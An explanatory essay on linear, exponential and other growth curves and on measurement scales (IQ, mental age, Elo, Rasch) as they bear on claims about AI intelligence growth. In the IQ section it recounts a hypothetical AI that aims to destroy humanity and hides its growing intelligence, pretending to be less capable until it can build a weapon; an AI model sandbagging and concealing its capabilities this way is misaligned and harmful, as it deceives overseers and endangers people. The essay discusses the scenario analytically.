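# Linear and Exponential Growth in Intelligence: What the Terms Mean and How the Two Models Compare

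## Linear and exponential growth defined

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every equal period, as the total in a money box does when its owner adds ten pounds a month. It grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as a debt does when the interest compounds. Both terms come from mathematics, and people apply both to artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes to the same systems over the same years.

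Much of the interest in how fast machine intelligence might grow goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers called the outcome the Singularity, a hypothetical moment when technology changes too fast for anyone to understand where it will lead. The computer scientist Ed Felten points out in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first post in a series for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that the Singularity is fundamentally a claim about a growth rate.

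Capability is what an agent can do, apart from any number assigned to it. Intelligence is capability across many kinds of task. A measure is a rule that assigns a number to each agent's capability. Linear and exponential growth describe how numbers change, so strictly speaking, only the measure can grow in either way.

### The two formulas

The formula for linear growth is

L(t) = a + bt

where a is the baseline (the starting value, from which growth is counted), b is the amount added per period, and t is the number of periods. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Linear Growth*, a textbook chapter, illustrates it with a collector who owns 437 soda bottles and buys 32 more each year. After 20 years he owns 437 + 32 × 20 = 1,077.

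The formula for exponential growth is

E(t) = a·g^t

where g is the factor by which the quantity multiplies in each period. Growth of 10% a year means g = 1.1.

In linear growth, the rate of change is constant, dL/dt = b, however large L becomes. In exponential growth, dE/dt = kE, where k is the natural logarithm of g, so a quantity three times as large grows three times as fast. The relative growth rate, which is the rate of change divided by the current value, is the constant k in exponential growth and b/(a + bt) in linear growth, where it falls as the quantity grows.

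A constant relative growth rate means a constant doubling time, equal to ln 2 / ln g. At 10% a year (g = 1.1), a quantity takes about 7.3 years to double, whether it is growing from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million.

Suppose two quantities start at 100, and one adds 10 every year while the other grows by 10% every year. Both gain 10 in the first year. After three years they stand at 130 and about 133, a difference that a rough measurement could easily miss. After 10 years they stand at 200 and about 259, and after 30 years at 400 and about 1,745. (University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Exponential Growth* runs the same calculation on a lake with 1,000 fish.) By year 30, the linear quantity's relative growth rate has fallen from 10% a year to 2.5%. It takes 10 years to reach 200, another 20 to reach 400, and another 40 to reach 800.

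All exponential growth looks linear at first, as Lienhard of the University of Houston notes, because over a short enough time E(t) is very nearly a + akt. A linear and an exponential model can therefore fit the same early data but give very different forecasts. In one of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln exercises, home energy use in the United States accounts for 962 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1990 and 1,182 million in 2000. A line and an exponential both pass exactly through those two points, but when extended to 2050, the line gives 2,282 million tons and the exponential about 3,308 million.

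### Exponential does not mean fast

In everyday English, "exponential" often just means "a lot". Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* defends including that sense in the dictionary, arguing that lexicographers follow usage. The loose sense is harmless in conversation but causes confusion in an argument about growth, because the mathematical sense implies nothing about speed. Cook (2008) writes in *Exponential growth doesn’t mean what you think it means* that exponential growth can be very fast but can also be "excruciatingly slow".

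Felten's example of slow exponential growth is a savings account that pays 1% a year. Each year the bank adds 1% of the current balance, so the balance grows exponentially by definition, but it takes about 70 years to double. In his second post for Princeton CITP, he adds that he does not expect the account to give him a "wealth explosion".

If that account starts with 100, and a line also starts at 100 but adds 10 a year, the account gains only 1 in the first year. It falls further behind every year until its balance reaches 1,000, when 1% is worth 10. That takes about 231 years, and by then the line has passed 2,400. The account overtakes the line in about year 364, when both are near 3,740. Any growing exponential eventually overtakes any straight line, but for many purposes that may happen too late to matter.

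Computer hardware grows much faster than a savings account. Felten takes Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months, or about 60% a year, and gets 33 doublings in roughly fifty years, a ten-billion-fold increase. The same formula applies to both, with a different value of g.

He also suggests recognising exponential growth by whether people naturally state it in percent per year or as a doubling time. This is a fair rule of thumb for economic output, which people have tracked for a long time, but weak evidence for anything newer. Anyone can compute a doubling time from two points on a straight line, and the mistake will not show until the next doubling takes longer than predicted.

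### The other shapes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, sorts the common growth shapes with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the measured quantity, and the exponent r sets how strongly its current size feeds back into its growth. With r = 0 there is no feedback, and A grows linearly. With r between 0 and 1, growth is polynomial, meaning that A rises roughly as a power of time. For example, r = ½ gives quadratic growth (t²). Polynomial growth of this kind eventually exceeds any linear growth but falls behind any exponential growth. With r = 1, growth is exponential.

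With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. This happens because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor. With r = 2 and the same start as before, 100 rising to 110 after a year, the solution is A(t) = 1,100/(11 − t). A takes 5.5 years to double, then 2.75, then 1.375, and infinitely many such doublings fit into 11 years.

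Logistic growth follows the equation dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), which is the exponential equation with an extra factor in brackets. K is a ceiling, such as the number of fish a lake can feed. While A is much smaller than K, the factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, growth slows toward zero, so the graph is S-shaped.

Superexponential growth is a wider class than hyperbolic growth. It covers any case in which the relative growth rate keeps rising past every fixed level, so that the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such growth need not end in a singularity, although many people assume it must, and in the equation above it does. If a quantity grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it follows roughly e^(0.05t²), which soon becomes enormous but is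 finite on every date.

All the curves below start at 100 and reach 110 after one year.

| Shape | Rule | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 10 a year | 200 | 400 |
| Quadratic | growth proportional to the square root of the value | 221 | 607 |
| Logistic | ceiling at 1,000 | 244 | 731 |
| Exponential | grows 10% a year | 259 | 1,745 |
| Superexponential, no singularity | grows 10%, then 11%, then 12%, and so on | 386 | about 66,600 |
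| Hyperbolic | 1,100/(11 − t) | 1,100 | none (infinite at year 11) |

Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially. A reader objected under the post that human population had done so over most of history, with its growth rate rising from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, supports the reader's case. It fitted a growth equation to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, and the best value of the exponent was close to 2, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. That makes the curve a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on November 13, 2026. The forecast did well for three decades, but from about 1993 actual population began to fall behind it as birth rates dropped, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would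 End on November 13, 2026* (2026). A hyperbola can therefore describe a long stretch of real history, and its singularity is best read as a date by which it must have stopped fitting the data.

### What a claim about growth has to name

Nobody can check a claim that something grows linearly or exponentially until the person making it has supplied:

- the quantity, meaning a measure with a unit, such as fish, dollars or points on a particular test
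- the baseline, since adding 10 a year is 10% growth from a start of 100 and only 1% from a start of 1,000
- the rate, which is b for a line and g, or the doubling time, for an exponential
- the time axis, which may be calendar time, model generations or research effort.

Changing the time axis can change the shape of a growth curve even when every measured value stays the same. Suppose the score of a developer's AI models on some measure doubles with each new generation. Plotted against the number of generations, the score grows exponentially. If every generation takes one year, it also grows exponentially in calendar time. But if the first generation takes one year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, a score that starts at 100 reaches 200 after one year, 400 after three and 800 after seven. Those points lie on the straight line 100 + 100t, where t is the time in years.

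Shortening the generations has the opposite effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on. Speed grows exponentially with the number of doublings but hyperbolically with time, with a singularity at the end of year four.

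Similarly, if each researcher-year produces the same gain, progress is linear in research effort. But if the number of researchers doubles every two years, progress over time soon comes close to exponential.

A growth curve keeps its shape on a new time axis only if the old and new units of time have a constant ratio, as months and years do. If AI made research run ten times faster throughout, a decade of progress would take a year, but linear growth would remain linear and exponential growth would remain exponential.

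Someone who says only that "AI's intelligence is growing exponentially" has specified the shape of the growth but nothing else on the list. "Intelligence" is not yet a quantity, because the speaker hasn't said which measure they mean, and it is a separate question whether any measure of intelligence has the zero and the unit that doubling requires. The speaker also hasn't given a baseline or a rate. Without a rate, the sentence would be true even of a score that grew by 1% a year, like Felten's savings. The tense suggests growth over calendar time, but a speaker might well use the same words to describe a chart of successive model generations.

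## The zero and the unit: when a capability can be said to double

Whether a quantity has doubled depends on where its measure puts zero, because doubling is a ratio. A savings account that goes from 100 to 200 pounds holds twice as much money, since a balance of zero means no money. On most measures of ability, zero does not mean no ability. Their makers chose the zero for convenience, and a different choice would make the same progress more or less than a doubling.

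### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) replied to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation. One member held that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its cause was meaningless until somebody explained what it would mean to add two sensations. Stevens thought this asked too much. In his account, anyone who assigns numbers by a consistent rule is measuring something, and the useful question is what kind of scale the rule produces. The answer depends on how freely the numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

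On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only the order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Three minerals numbered 1, 2 and 3 could equally well be numbered 1, 50 and 51, because any renumbering that keeps the order preserves the information.

On an interval scale, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. Values can be renumbered by any formula x′ = mx + c with m positive, where m changes the size of the unit and c moves the zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit works this way, with m = 1.8 and c = 32. So does converting dates from one calendar to another.

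A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only allowed re-numbering is x′ = mx, as when someone converts inches to feet. Length, weight and simple counts are ratio scales. (Stevens also described a nominal scale, whose numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts.)

A claim about the numbers describes the thing measured only if it stays true under every renumbering the scale allows. Suppose the temperature rises from 10°C to 20°C. The Celsius figure doubles, but the same change is a 36% rise in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68) and a rise of about 3.5% in kelvins (from 283 to 293). The physical change is the same on all three scales, so at most one of these proportional increases can describe it.

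Only the kelvin figure has a physical meaning, because zero kelvin is the lowest possible temperature. The pressure of a gas in a sealed container is very nearly proportional to its temperature in kelvins. Doubling the pressure of a gas that starts at 10°C requires heating it to about 293°C, which is twice its starting temperature in kelvins. Heating it to 20°C raises the pressure by only 3.5%.

### What each growth claim needs

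Suppose a quantity has yearly values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Moving the zero of its scale could add 100 to each value, giving 101, 102, 104 and 108. These values no longer double, and their yearly growth rates are about 1%, 2% and 4%. But the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4 on both scales, so each gain is still twice the one before.

Re-numbering an interval scale by x′ = mx + c turns an exponential a·g^t into m·a·g^t + c. The gain from one period to the next is then m·a·g^t·(g − 1), so each gain is still g times the previous one, whatever m and c are. A straight line a + bt becomes (ma + c) + mbt, which is still a straight line but with a new baseline and slope. An interval scale is therefore enough to distinguish a straight line from an exponential shape and to give a doubling time for the gains. It isn't enough to give a doubling time for the quantity itself, because that depends on c.

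Growth on an ordinal scale can't be called linear or exponential, because only the order of the values means anything. An order-preserving transformation can turn 1, 2, 4, 8 into 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a straight line, or into 1, 5, 7, 8, where growth slows. On an ordinal scale, all three series contain the same information.

| Claim | Ordinal scale | Interval scale | Ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|
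| The new system is more capable than the old one | yes | yes | yes |
| Capability rose by the same amount every year | no | yes | yes |
| Each year's gain was twice the one before | no | yes | yes |
| Capability doubled, or grew by 10% | no | no | yes |

By this result, a claim of exponential progress doesn't always need a true zero, although people sometimes say it does. "It doubles every year" needs one, but "it is following an exponential curve above some unknown floor" doesn't. The weaker claim takes more data to check. Three measurements give two gains and so only one ratio between them, and it takes a fourth to see whether that ratio stays the same.

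Stevens made a similar claim about logarithms, which turn exponential growth into a straight line. He wrote that only with ratio scales "may we properly indulge in logarithmic transformations". He was right about the values themselves. The base-2 logarithms of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which form a straight line, but if we add 100 to each value, the logarithms of 101, 102, 104 and 108 curve upwards. The shape of the line on a logarithmic chart therefore depends on the choice of zero. Taking logarithms of the gains is safe, however, because the gains are 1, 2 and 4 in both series. In one of Stevens's own examples, dates form an interval scale, but the periods between them form a ratio scale because a period of no time is a true zero. The same is true of differences on any interval scale.

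His sentence, read literally, also conflicts with his rule for ordinal scales. That rule allows any renumbering that preserves order, and taking logarithms of positive numbers preserves order. Doing so on an ordinal scale loses no information, because the numbers convey only order.

Statisticians have long criticised Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, which they argue ignores both the old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection has some force against anyone who forbids a useful calculation because the data are "only ordinal". Stevens himself conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results from averages that his rules forbid. But the table above depends only on arithmetic, not on any rule about permitted statistics.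 If renumbering a scale can make a doubling disappear without losing any information, the doubling came from the numbering.

A measure's scale type depends on what its user takes it to measure. Suppose one pupil answers 15 of 40 questions correctly and another answers 30. The scores form a ratio scale as counts of correct answers, so 30 is twice 15, but they may be only ordinal as a measure of mathematical ability. If the teacher adds 20 questions so easy that both pupils answer all of them correctly, the scores become 35 and 50, and the second pupil's lead shrinks from 100% to 43% although neither pupil's ability has changed. A table that Stevens published in 1959, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists counts as a ratio scale but raw test scores as an ordinal one.

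### IQ

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the best-known measure of human intelligence. The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large sample of people, ranks their raw scores, and fits the ranks to a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 100. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean, is set at 15. Someone who outscores half the sample gets 100. Someone who outscores 84% gets 115, one standard deviation above the mean, and someone who outscores about 97.7% gets 130.

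An IQ of 150 means that about one person in 2,300 scores at least that high. It doesn't mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. The test's publisher could just as easily have chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and the same two people would score 833 and 500, a difference of 67%. With a mean of zero, the percentage would be undefined. An IQ of 0 is the point 6.67 standard deviations below the mean, and the scale's construction doesn't make that point the absence of intelligence.

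IQ may not even be an interval scale. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the publisher fitted the scores to a bell curve, but test takers' ranks alone would fit many other curves. Stevens's 1959 table lists standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales, but with a question mark. IQ also can't measure growth in a whole population. If everyone improved at the test and the publisher fitted the new scores to the same curve, the average would still be 100.

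This is awkward for writers who use IQ to describe the growth of AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a blog post about a debate on how quickly AI could transform the world, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to destroy humanity and "whose IQ is doubling every six months". Its IQ is now 200, and it suspects that it needs 800 to build the necessary weapon, so its best strategy is to pretend to be less intelligent than it is and wait a year.

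On the bell curve, an IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, several times the world's population, and an IQ of 800 to roughly one in 10^475. No sample could include people this rare, so no publisher could assign these scores. Even if somebody extended the scale by declaring every 15 points an equal step, "doubling" would still depend on where zero was placed. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the AI's IQs of 200, 400 and 800 would become 1,167, 2,500 and 5,167. Each score is slightly more than double the last, though the gains, 1,333 and 2,667, do double. If the steps really were equal, the AI's growth would therefore still be exponential on the new scale, but its score would not exactly double every six months.

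Alexander's argument assumes an AI that can't build the weapon yet, expects to be able to in a year, and can hide its progress until then. We can state all three conditions without these numbers or a scale of intelligence.

A more careful passage in the same post imagines an AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a better test score, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Alexander's point is that growth can be steady on the right measure and still surprise everyone. This works as a thought experiment because it supposes a ratio scale that nobody has yet found. The word "IQ" is misleading, though, because on the real IQ scale a score of 0.1 is a point far down the human bell curve and nowhere near the capability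 of a primitive program.

Stevens saw no need to define zero intelligence. He argued that human attributes usually exist in amounts that are large compared with the differences between people, much as everyday temperatures all lie far above absolute zero. A weather forecaster can therefore ignore absolute zero, and a psychologist who compares adults can ignore zero intelligence. The argument fails for a system that has developed from almost nothing, because its capability is not large compared with the amount it has changed.

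### Mental age

Psychologists have tried several times to give intelligence a proper zero and unit. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who devised the first intelligence test, made the earliest attempt. A child who performs like an average eight-year-old has a mental age of eight, whatever the child's real age. The original intelligence quotient was mental age divided by real age, times 100, so a six-year-old with a mental age of nine had an IQ of 150. That score meant the child's mental age was 50% above their real age, a meaningful ratio because age has a zero at birth and a fixed unit, the year.

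In *The Mental Age Concept*, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone called the concept a failure. He pointed out that its users had two definitions and didn't always notice the difference. The more common one defines the mental age for a score as the age at which that score is average, and the other defines it as the average age of the people who get that score. These give different answers, for the same reason that a table of average weight for each height differs from a table of average height for each weight. Suppose six-year-olds average 20 points on a test taken by children aged 4 to 12. The children who score exactly 20 will include some slow ten-year-olds, and their average age might be six and a half.

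Mental age is even harder to define for adults because, in the tests of the time, average performance stopped rising at about 16. A score that was average for 16-year-olds was therefore also average for 40-year-olds, and on the usual definition it had both mental ages. Testers often treated the average performance at 16 or 18 as the adult level. Thurstone noted that taking the lowest age at which a score is average would also fix the definition, but he asked why anyone would use age as a scale when its relation to intelligence is "imperfect and non-linear".

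Mental age therefore can't describe anything beyond the average adult. A system could double its mental age from 8 to 16, but no group of people has an average performance that would count as 32. Below that ceiling, an average child gains exactly one year of mental age per year, so the average child's growth is linear by definition, however quickly or slowly the child's abilities develop. Doubling from 4 to 8 doubles the number of years an average child takes to reach that level, but it doesn't measure how much more the child can do.

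Thurstone wanted to replace mental age with a child's standing among others of the same age, either as a percentile or in standard deviations from the mean. An eight-year-old might be at the 70th percentile among eight-year-olds and at the 50th among ten-year-olds. This measure removes the contradictions and works for adults. But it is worse than mental age for studying growth, because a child who learns at the average pace stays at the 50th percentile for life.

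### Thurstone's absolute zero

Two years later, Thurstone's *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928) announced a discovery about the variability of intelligence that would allow psychologists to locate its true zero. Thurstone also expected to get from it the first true curve of mental growth and the age at which the intelligence measured by tests begins.

The proposal builds on Thurstone's method for putting different ages on one scale, introduced in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925). The method assumes that intelligence among children of any one age is roughly normally distributed. The share of children who answer a question correctly then determines the question's place on the scale. If half of them get it right, the question sits at the group's average. If 84% do, it sits one standard deviation below the average.

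Questions that two age groups both answer can link the groups. The following numbers are invented, but they show the steps.

1. Half of the six-year-olds and 84% of the eight-year-olds answer question A correctly. Question A is therefore at the six-year-olds' average, and one eight-year-old standard deviation below the eight-year-olds' average.
2. An easier question, B, gets correct answers from 84% of the six-year-olds and 93% of the eight-year-olds. That puts it one standard deviation below the average for the six-year-olds and 1.5 below for the eight-year-olds.
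3. The distance from A to B is thus one standard deviation among six-year-olds but only half of one among eight-year-olds. The younger group has half the spread.
4. Call the older group's average 0 and its spread 1. The younger group then has an average of −1 and a spread of 0.5. If spread keeps falling in a straight line as the average falls, it reaches zero at −2.

Thurstone treated that point as the zero of intelligence, reasoning that a group's spread can't be less than nothing. Counting from there, the six-year-olds average 1 and the eight-year-olds average 2, so the older children would literally be twice as intelligent. Physicists had found absolute zero in a similar way, by measuring how the pressure of a gas falls as it cools and extending the line to the temperature where no pressure would remain. Thurstone used results from at least six tests, including the Otis and Dearborn tests.

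But the physicists had more support for their line. Many different gases gave the same temperature, and a theory of heat later explained why. Thurstone's line depends on the assumption of normal distributions, which the test results alone can't confirm. If real ability were 10 raised to the power of the scale value, the same children would give the same answers, but ability within each age group would follow a lopsided curve instead of a bell curve. The eight-year-olds would have ten times the ability of the six-year-olds, and Thurstone's zero would correspond to an ability of 0.01 instead of zero.

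A lack of spread in a group also gives little reason to think the group lacks ability. A thousand identical copies of a chess program have no spread, but they may all play excellent chess.

### Reaction time

Reaction time avoids these difficulties because time has a zero and a unit. Someone who responds in 200 milliseconds is twice as fast as someone who takes 400, and converting to seconds doesn't change that ratio. This is partly why psychologists have long used reaction time to measure mental ability.

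The objection is that the ratio measures speed rather than intelligence. People who react faster do tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, but the link is too weak to infer that doubling one doubles the other. Someone who halves their reaction time with practice has not doubled their intelligence. The difference is even clearer with AI. An operator who runs the same model on better hardware may get the same answers in half the time, and most people would say the model had become faster but no more intelligent.

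The same happens with other countable quantities. Vocabulary size and the number of digits a person can repeat from memory are both measured on ratio scales. A learner who knows 500 words of a language and learns 1,000 more becomes able to hold a conversation, while a fluent speaker who learns 1,000 more may hardly notice the difference.

### When schoolchildren's growth depends on the scale

In school testing, the choice of scale can determine whether a gap between pupils appears to grow or shrink. Suppose a weaker pupil scores 10 in an early grade and 40 a few years later, while a stronger pupil goes from 20 to 60. The gap has grown from 10 points to 20. But if the school reported the logarithms of the scores, the gap would have shrunk, because the stronger pupil's score was twice the weaker one's at the start and only one and a half times it at the end. Both scales rank the four results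 in the same order, so if the test is only ordinal, there is no fact about whether the gap widened. If the weaker pupil had overtaken the stronger, however, every order-preserving scale would show it.

Comparing groups by their averages is even less reliable, because rescaling the scores can change which group has the higher average. If one pair of pupils scores 10 and 90 and another pair scores 45 and 45, the first pair has the higher average, 50 against 45. Taking square roots preserves the order of all the scores but gives the second pair the higher average, about 6.7 against 6.3. Stevens made the general point that the median keeps its place under any order-preserving transformation, but the mean does not.

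The same problem arises with real tests. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, Thurstone criticised the common practice of using the spread of pupils' scores as the unit. A unit has to stay the same size, but he argued that the spread varies from one age to another. To demonstrate this, he applied his own scaling method to educational test data. If a pupil stays one standard deviation above her grade's average all the way through school, her lead is constant when the spread is the unit, but on a scale like Thurstone's it changes whenever the spread does.

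He may have been right about the older unit, but his own unit depends on his method's assumption of normal distributions, so it doesn't settle how much the differences between pupils really grow or shrink. A researcher could report constant or changing gaps from tests of the same skill, depending on the scaling method.

Following the same children for longer doesn't solve the problem. Bayley (1949), who studied a small group from birth to the age of 18, explained that she would ideally have had a single test in absolute units that suited every age, so that she could compare the speed of growth at different ages directly. No such test existed, and it is hard to imagine one, because an examiner learns nothing about a baby from a question that challenges an eighteen-year-old. Test makers who want to follow pupils through school still have to join separate tests into one long scale, which is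 called vertical scaling. Depending on the method, the differences between pupils can widen or narrow with age.

A similar problem arises with AI, since tests that were hard for older systems are too easy for newer ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch chose the index's zero and unit, so a doubled score does not mean a doubled capability, as with Elo ratings in chess.

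### "Ten times human intelligence"

Forecasts about AI sometimes mention systems with ten times the intelligence of an average adult. Critics take the phrase literally. It seems to imply that one could give the adult and the machine each a number, and that the machine's would be ten times the adult's. They accept that one can compare the two on their error rate over a large set of tasks, the time they take or the cost of the work. But somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts to turn such results into a single number, and a different choice would give a different multiple.

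Defenders of the term say that nobody means it literally. Programmers talk about a "10x engineer" without believing that this person has ten times as many units of intelligence. They mean someone far more productive, ideally ten times as productive, and they would expect a much smaller difference in ability to be enough to produce that gap. Many useful words for human qualities are equally vague, and the defenders see no reason for this one to be more precise.

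The critics can reply that the engineer's case is easier, because an employer can at least try to estimate the value of an engineer's work in dollars. This seems right, and it shows how to repair the phrase. Money and finished tasks have a true zero, so "ten times as productive as an average adult at this kind of work" is a ratio someone could check. Both sides could accept it, as long as the forecaster names the work and makes claims only about productivity.

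That last condition matters for growth claims because productivity and intelligence need not grow together. Ten copies of the same AI system, working separately, can finish about ten times as many tasks as one copy. If the operator doubles the number of copies every year, output may grow exponentially while the intelligence of each copy stays the same.

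## How the same progress can be linear in one measure and exponential in another

Since taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line without changing the order of any two systems, some people conclude that intelligence has no true growth curve. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose some measure A of intelligence grows exponentially, so that A = a·g^t.
2. Then log A = log a + t·log g, which is a straight line.
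3. Log A ranks every pair of systems exactly as A does.
4. Rankings are all that anyone knows about intelligence, so nothing makes A a better measure than log A.
5. Therefore there is no fact about whether intelligence grows exponentially or linearly.

The same argument works in reverse. If A grows linearly, as a + bt, then exp A grows exponentially, by a factor of e^b in every period. The mathematics is beyond dispute, so a critic has to dispute the claim that rankings are all anyone knows.

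A commenter raised this objection under Aaron Roth's *Takeoff Speed: Simple Asymptotics in a Toy Model*, a blog post about how quickly the intelligence of a self-improving AI would grow. In one version of Roth's model, intelligence grows linearly, which he dismisses as "Hardly an explosion." The commenter replied that such an analysis means little without a defined scale of intelligence. If we measure intelligence by exp(I) instead of Roth's I, the same version of the model gives exponential growth.

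### Turning any rising curve into any other

The logarithm is only one example of an order-preserving transformation. If a measure follows a continuous curve that always rises, we can choose an order-preserving transformation that turns it into any other such curve over the same period.

1. Because f always rises, it takes each value x on only one date. Call that date f⁻¹(x).
2. Give x the new number φ(x) = g(f⁻¹(x)), which is the value of the preferred curve on that date.
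3. A higher x belongs to a later date, and g is higher on later dates, so φ preserves the order.
4. On date t the old measure stands at f(t), and its new number is g(f⁻¹(f(t))) = g(t), as required.

Suppose the best AI system scores 100, 104, 150 and 151 in four successive years. Renumbering those scores as 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the growth linear, while renumbering them as 1, 2, 4 and 8 makes it exponential.

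The simplest choice is g(t) = t, which numbers each level of capability by the date the best system reached it. Progress on this measure is always one year per year. Mental age works the same way for the average child. Labeling systems "2023-level" or "2025-level" would show linear progress at the frontier even if researchers had doubled their pace between those years.

However, the same transformation must apply to every system's score, so it cannot always make every developer's progress linear. Suppose one developer's systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years and another's score 1, 3, 5 and 7. They start level, the second developer leads after one and two years, and the first leads after three. Two different straight lines that start at the same point never meet again, so no order-preserving transformation can make both developers' progress linear. Knowing only the order of the scores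 can therefore be enough to rule out a shared measure on which every developer progresses linearly.

### Chess ratings

In chess, players have two natural measures of the same skill. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 3 has odds of 3 to 1 against a player of strength 1, and so wins 75% of their games. (Elo, the usual rating system in chess, counts a draw as half a win.) As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with some arbitrary constants that help the numbers match an older ranking system:

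rating = 400 · log₁₀(strength) + constant

A gain of 400 points therefore multiplies strength by 10, a gain of about 120 points doubles it, and a gain of 50 points multiplies it by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33. A chess program that gains 50 points every year is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength, which grows about 33% a year and doubles every 2.4 years.

The table follows such a program from a rating of 1,600. It compares the program with an opponent who stays at 2,000.

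| Year | Elo rating | Strength (opponent = 1) | Expected score against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 4 | 1,800 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 12 | 2,200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 16 | 2,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 2,600 | 32 | 97% |

The rating grows linearly, the strength grows exponentially and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, although all three describe the same games. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives chess as an example of the confusion this has caused. Some papers report that AI has improved only linearly at chess, in contrast to other fields, when they could equally have reported that its odds of beating a fixed player improved exponentially.

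Game results can test the model that both measures share, but they can't show which measure is right. If Ann's odds against Ben are 2 to 1 and Ben's against Carl are 3 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that Ann's odds against Carl are 6 to 1. Real players need not obey this rule, and it probably fails for someone who moves at random or plays perfectly. Where it holds, the expected score depends only on the difference between two players' Elo ratings, and most other ways of numbering the players would lose that property.

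Similarly, the expected score depends only on the ratio of two strengths. The results can't show whether differences or ratios are the better measure, because both scales give the same predictions. They also don't determine how fast strength grows. If we replaced strength with its square root, the odds would be the square of the ratio and the predictions would stay the same, but the program in the table would improve by about 15% a year instead of 33%.

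### Test answers

The Rasch model, which test makers use to put pupils and questions on a common scale, has the same structure. It treats each answer as a game between a pupil and a question:

odds of a correct answer = ability / difficulty

Taking logarithms gives

log odds = log ability − log difficulty

so the logarithm of ability corresponds to an Elo rating, and ability itself to Bradley–Terry strength. Test makers usually work with the logarithms, but as in chess, the answers are equally consistent with either.

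Suppose a pupil's ability doubles every year, and the teacher keeps asking easy questions with a difficulty of 1 and hard questions with a difficulty of 16.

| Year | Ability | Base-2 logarithm of ability | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 89% | 33% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 94% | 50% |

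The pupil's yearly gain shrinks from 17 percentage points to 5 on the easy questions and grows from 5 to 17 on the hard ones. A teacher would therefore think the pupil was slowing down if they looked only at the easy test, and speeding up if they looked only at the hard one. The same thing can happen when researchers track AI systems by the percentage of tasks they complete, because the difficulty of the tasks affects the shape of the curve.

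### How far apart are two chess players?

The choice between odds and their logarithms also matters for comparing gaps. In an online discussion about how widely human abilities vary, one participant claimed that the gap in chess ability between Magnus Carlsen and the median human is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and an unintelligent one. Another disagreed, using rough ratings of 0 for someone who plays at random, 1,000 for the median player and 2,850 for Carlsen.

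The median player leads the random one by 1,000 Elo points, and Carlsen leads the median player by 1,850, which is less than twice as much. In odds, the median player's lead is about 316 to 1 and Carlsen's is about 42,000 to 1, which is 133 times as large.

The best argument for odds is that they describe what happens in games. The median player scores about 316 points for every point he concedes to the random player, and Carlsen scores about 42,000 for every point he concedes to the median player. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so huge differences in odds look modest. On this view, anyone comparing the gaps should first convert the ratings back to odds.

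The other participant answered that gaps should add up. If Ben outscores Ann by 10 to 1, and Cath outscores Ben by 10 to 1, the gap between Ann and Cath should be twice as large as either of those two equal gaps. Measured in odds, however, it is 100 to 1, or ten times as large. Carlsen's lead has the same problem. It is supposedly 133 times the median player's lead over the random one, but two of those smaller leads added together would reach a rating of 3,000, which is higher than Carlsen's.

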